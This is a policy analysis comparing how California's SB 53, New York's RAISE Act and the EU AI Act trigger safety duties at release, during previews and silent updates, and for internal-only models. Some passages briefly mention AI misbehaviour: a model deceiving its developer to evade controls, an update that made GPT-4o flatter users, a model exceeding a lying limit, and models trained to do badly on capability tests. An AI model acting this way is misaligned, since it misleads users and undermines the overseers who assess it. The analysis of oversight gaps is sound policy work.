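Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report to the office in writing. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on serious incidents, with the details anonymised and combined, but the law does not provide for a similar report on the summaries.

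### Enforcement, and the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI has been accused of breaching SB 53 by launching the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Under that law, a court can penalize a large developer only for failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, failing to report a serious incident, or failing to follow its own safety framework.

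The duty to follow the framework is the most unusual, because it makes a company's own policy legally enforceable. When xAI announced a coding model in 2025 that exceeded the company's own limit on lying, it risked only criticism. If a large developer broke its own policy in this way today with a model above the threshold, California could take it to court.

The company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A dispute over a launch may therefore depend on the exact wording the company chose, and a company with a vague framework faces less legal risk than one that committed itself to precise limits.

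Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog group that believes a company has broken the law can complain but cannot sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum for each violation is always less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Bad publicity from losing such a case would probably cost a company more than the penalty.

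### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Soon after New York's governor signed the act, Kwon and Casper compared it with SB 53 in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) and found the provisions on deployment and internal use nearly identical. Both laws define "deploy" as giving a third party access, and both provide for confidential quarterly summaries.

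New York goes further in two respects. Large developers must register with the state's Department of Financial Services and renew their registration every two years. WXXI News reported in October that registration would start in November 2026, before the rest of the Act applies. Developers must also report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in the Act of California's whistleblower protections, and the Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

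Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they are complying with its safety requirements. The audit is due whether or not the company has launched a model that year.

### The European Union: "placing on the market"

The main trigger in the EU's AI Act, placing a model on the market, comes from product law. *Article 3* defines it as "the first making available" of a model on the Union market. The law firm Freshfields explains that this must happen in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay. The European Commission's examples, as listed by Freshfields, include access through an API, a chatbot on a web page and a mobile app.

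The EU AI Act mostly exempts testing done before a model is placed on the market. The Act applies to "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks, but its definition excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A recital in the Act limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of such activities. This matters for a model that employees both study and use for everyday work. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own, so a company could argue that its mixed use is still exempt.

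The European Commission has issued guidance that narrows the exemption for internal models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can place a model on the market by using it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A company could therefore release a model in the legal sense without letting any outsider use it. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on this reading.

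Some duties begin before release. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. This duty can arise well before launch, and even before training starts if the developer has planned a large enough run. Publishing the weights does not exempt such a model, whereas the White House framework of August 2026 excludes open models.

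Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It requires a safety framework, which the company must confirm within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. For example, a company without a framework might learn on 1 September that a model will pass the threshold. If it used all the time allowed, it would notify the Commission on 15 September and confirm its framework on 13 October, and could launch on 27 October. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, must receive an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of its confirmation, so normally at least a week before launch.

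The framework describes a company's general approach. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the company gives the AI Office evidence about a particular model in a Model Report before placing the model on the market. The company must also complete a full assessment of systemic risks before then. Charnock and colleagues point out that the report has to describe how the model has been used, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The AI Office can therefore learn about a model's earlier internal use once the company decides to market it.

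California's reports are for the public, whereas under the Code the Model Report goes to the AI Office, which treats it as confidential under the AI Act. A regulator with the full report can ask better questions than a reader of a short public summary, but customers have to trust the regulator to ask them.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and some of those models may be retired before then. Google planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro in October 2026, nearly ten months before the deadline.

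### The definitions applied to five cases

The table applies these texts to five ways of using or releasing a model. In each case, the model is large enough to be covered, and its developer is a large one that follows the European code. The California column covers the public transparency report, and the EU column covers the assessment and Model Report due before marketing. The answers follow the wording of the laws, which courts may read differently.

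| Case | California (SB 53) | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted partner preview | Covered if partners mainly use the model for their own work: section 22757.11(e)(1). Not covered if they mainly evaluate it: (e)(2) | Covered if the developer supplies it commercially to a partner in the EU: Article 3(9) |
| Public "experimental" model | Covered: section 22757.11(e)(1) | Covered: Article 3(9) |
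| Anonymous launch | Unclear: depends on the "primary purpose" of access, section 22757.11(e)(2) | Unclear: depends on the definition of "provider" |
| Silent update | Unclear: the developer decides what is "substantially modified", section 22757.12(a)(6) and (c) | Unclear: not a first supply under Article 3(9), but a material change requires an updated report under Measure 7.6 of the Code |
| In-house use only | Not covered: no third party has access, section 22757.11(e)(1). Confidential summaries are due under section 22757.12(d) | Unclear: depends on whether the use is essential to a product or service, or affects people's rights |

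#### Restricted previews

Project Glasswing looks like deployment under SB 53, because the partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. If it was, Anthropic had to publish a report on the model, though the law would not have required one as long as the 244-page report the company published.

Google's previews are harder to classify because Google wanted defenders both to use Gemini 4 Argon and to give feedback while it refined the guardrails. The law does not specify how to identify the primary purpose when there are two. The better reading is that a security team protecting its own network is using the model, even if the team also reports faults, because otherwise any company could avoid the duty by asking users for feedback.

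Both laws therefore tend to require documents at the start of a staged release. This helps the first partners and anyone who wants to read about the model before it reaches the public. But the developer may not have to write a new report when it later opens the model to millions more people. The EU requirement applies when the model is *first* supplied. California's applies when a model is new or substantially modified, and giving more people access does not modify it.

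The difference in risk can be large. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a developer could plausibly treat them as one model under both laws. The Code partly fills this gap by requiring companies to run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Its examples include changes in user access, but each company chooses its own trigger points and must justify them in its framework.

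SB 53 also requires the report to give the model's "release date" but does not define the term. For Argon, a developer could defend either 30 September, when Google announced the model for its first partners, or 13 October, when paying customers got it. Anyone using these reports to measure documentation lags will need to check which date the company chose.

#### Public previews and anonymous launches

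A label such as "experimental" makes no difference under either law. People who use a public preview for homework or programming are plainly using the model, even if the developer argues that it opened the preview mainly for evaluation. Covering public previews is probably the most useful effect of the new laws, because Google maintained in 2025 that its full report could wait until general availability.

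An anonymous test on Arena fits the exception better, since visitors go there to compare models. The coding work people gave Ox Alpha on OpenRouter looks much more like use, even though Z.ai said it wanted feedback.

If an anonymous launch counts as deployment under SB 53, the developer can hardly stay anonymous, because the law requires it to publish the report on its own website and include a way to contact the company. Developers may redact trade secrets, but hiding which model the report covers would defeat the report's purpose. Many models launched under code names may be too small for the requirement to apply.

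The European Commission describes a provider as a company that places a model on the EU market "under its own name or trademark". A developer that releases a model under a code name could argue that it is not a provider because it used neither. A court would probably reject this argument because it would reward companies for hiding their identity. The regulator would also have to find out which company to question.

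#### Silent updates

Developers can change a model's behaviour without making a change that either law clearly covers. SB 53 concerns the model itself, so a new system prompt or a fault in the serving software would probably not count. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users did change the model, but the developer's own criteria determine whether such a change is substantial.

The European approach is broader. Under the Code, companies should also consider the software around a model and the computing power available when it runs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the full risk process applies before a significant update as well as before a new release. Kwon and Casper give two examples from the Code of changes that can require a new report: giving a model access to more tools and increasing the computing it uses to answer.

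Neither law clearly requires a developer to tell users which version of a model they are using. Google, for example, redirected the name of its March 2025 Gemini preview to the May version. A timely report on the May version would have met a duty like California's, but people using the old name could still have missed the change.

#### Models that stay in-house

European law is the least settled on whether internal use counts as release. If Anthropic sells a model in Europe that was trained on data generated by its internal Model 2, the Commission could call that use of Model 2 essential to the product. Anthropic could reply that Model 2 was convenient but not essential, because another model could have produced the data.

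Kwon and Casper describe another route to the same result. The AI Act also covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and a recital treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. An internal coding agent with access to company files would usually qualify. They argue that the research exemption shouldn't apply to it, because the exemption is for systems built solely for scientific research, not for speeding up the development of a commercial product. Their reading is reasonable but untested, and it concerns systems used in the EU, so it is less useful for a model that employees use only in San Francisco.

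Duties to report incidents depend less on release. In the EU, companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to BCLP. Kwon and Casper read this duty as covering models that are never released. California's definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower. If an intrusion like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage, it probably would not count unless the model had deceived its developer to evade the developer's controls, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. The law also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it.

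### Three gaps in the rules on internal models

Kwon and Casper examined SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU rules and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They found three gaps that could leave an internal model without the oversight lawmakers intended.

In California and New York, a developer has to review its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of employees using the model, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. The federal bill would require every covered developer to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but its ban on deployment without compliance would apply only once a model left the developer's custody. A company that never released a model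 could therefore ignore the request without triggering the ban.

Assessments at a single point in time create the second gap. Customers want a product that stays the same for a while, but a company can alter an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system assessed in January that receives daily fine-tuning and new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, although the company judged each change too small to report. A company can also adapt one assessed model into several, each for a different job. The quarterly summaries somewhat limit how long this can continue, but they contain the company's conclusions without the supporting data.

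The third is a shortage of information. Outsiders don't use, test or complain about an internal model as they do a public one, so a regulator may not know that it exists. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials need information to establish that a company is covered, but cannot demand it until they have done so. New York's register lists the companies officials can ask, but not the models those companies use internally or what the models can do.

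The paper analyses legal texts, so it shows how a company could escape oversight but not that any company has. The circular problem is also less serious for now because the companies most likely to be covered are well known. Californian officials can suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic train very large models without consulting a register. The lack of verification is harder to dismiss, because these laws give a regulator no independent way to check whether a reassuring summary is accurate, apart from whistleblowers in California.

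### Release, capability or the calendar

Lawmakers could attach duties to moments other than release. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to set up safety programmes before they started training a very expensive model, and to assess its risks before "using or releasing" it. The assessment rule would therefore have covered internal models as well as public ones.

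A major advantage of using release as the trigger for reporting is that everyone can see it. A court can decide whether a report is late without estimating how dangerous the model is. The timing also suits customers, who need the report when they start using a model.

Legal duties that begin at release come too late for accidents that happen inside the company beforehand, and may never apply if the model isn't released. Kwon and Casper warn that companies could keep their most capable systems internal, where oversight is weakest. The current duties are probably too light to cause this by themselves. Preparing a system card costs little compared with the income from a leading model, and the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed mentioned competition and scarce computing power as reasons for keeping models back. The incentive would grow if lawmakers made release much more expensive without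 regulating internal use.

Duties tied to capability address the danger more directly. A company would have to act once its model could, for instance, carry out a cyberattack without help, whoever was using it. But capability is hard to measure. If a law had set the limit at 40-hour tasks, OpenAI and the regulator could have reached opposite conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol by citing different METR estimates, which ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270. Companies might also train models to do badly on the decisive tests, which officials would need to replace as models improved.

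Kwon and Casper suggest looking instead at how a company uses a model internally. Duties could begin when the company relies on the model for important work, gives it access to sensitive systems or runs it with reduced safeguards. These criteria fit the risk well, but the regulator would again depend on the company's description of its use.

Lawmakers have mostly used computing power as a substitute for capability. A developer can calculate it in advance, and it can trigger duties before release, as the EU's two-week notification does. It is a rough guide to danger, since a smaller model trained with better methods may be more capable than a larger one. It is also hard for outsiders to check. California's legislature recognised this problem and required the California Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider,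 among other points, whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

Fixed reporting dates are the simplest way to cover internal models. A company must file a quarterly report whether it calls its work research, testing or deployment, and the regulator can see when one is missing. But a model can become much more capable the day after a report, and fixed dates don't help members of the public who start using a new model between reports.

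These triggers suit different duties, so lawmakers can use more than one. Companies should publish public documents at release, because that is when customers need them. The duty to notify officials can start at a computing threshold, which gives them time to prepare. Reports on internal use work best on fixed dates, with an extra report after a major change. The company would still decide which changes were major. An annual audit like the one Illinois requires could test those decisions if the auditor saw the full record of changes, including those the company chose not to report.
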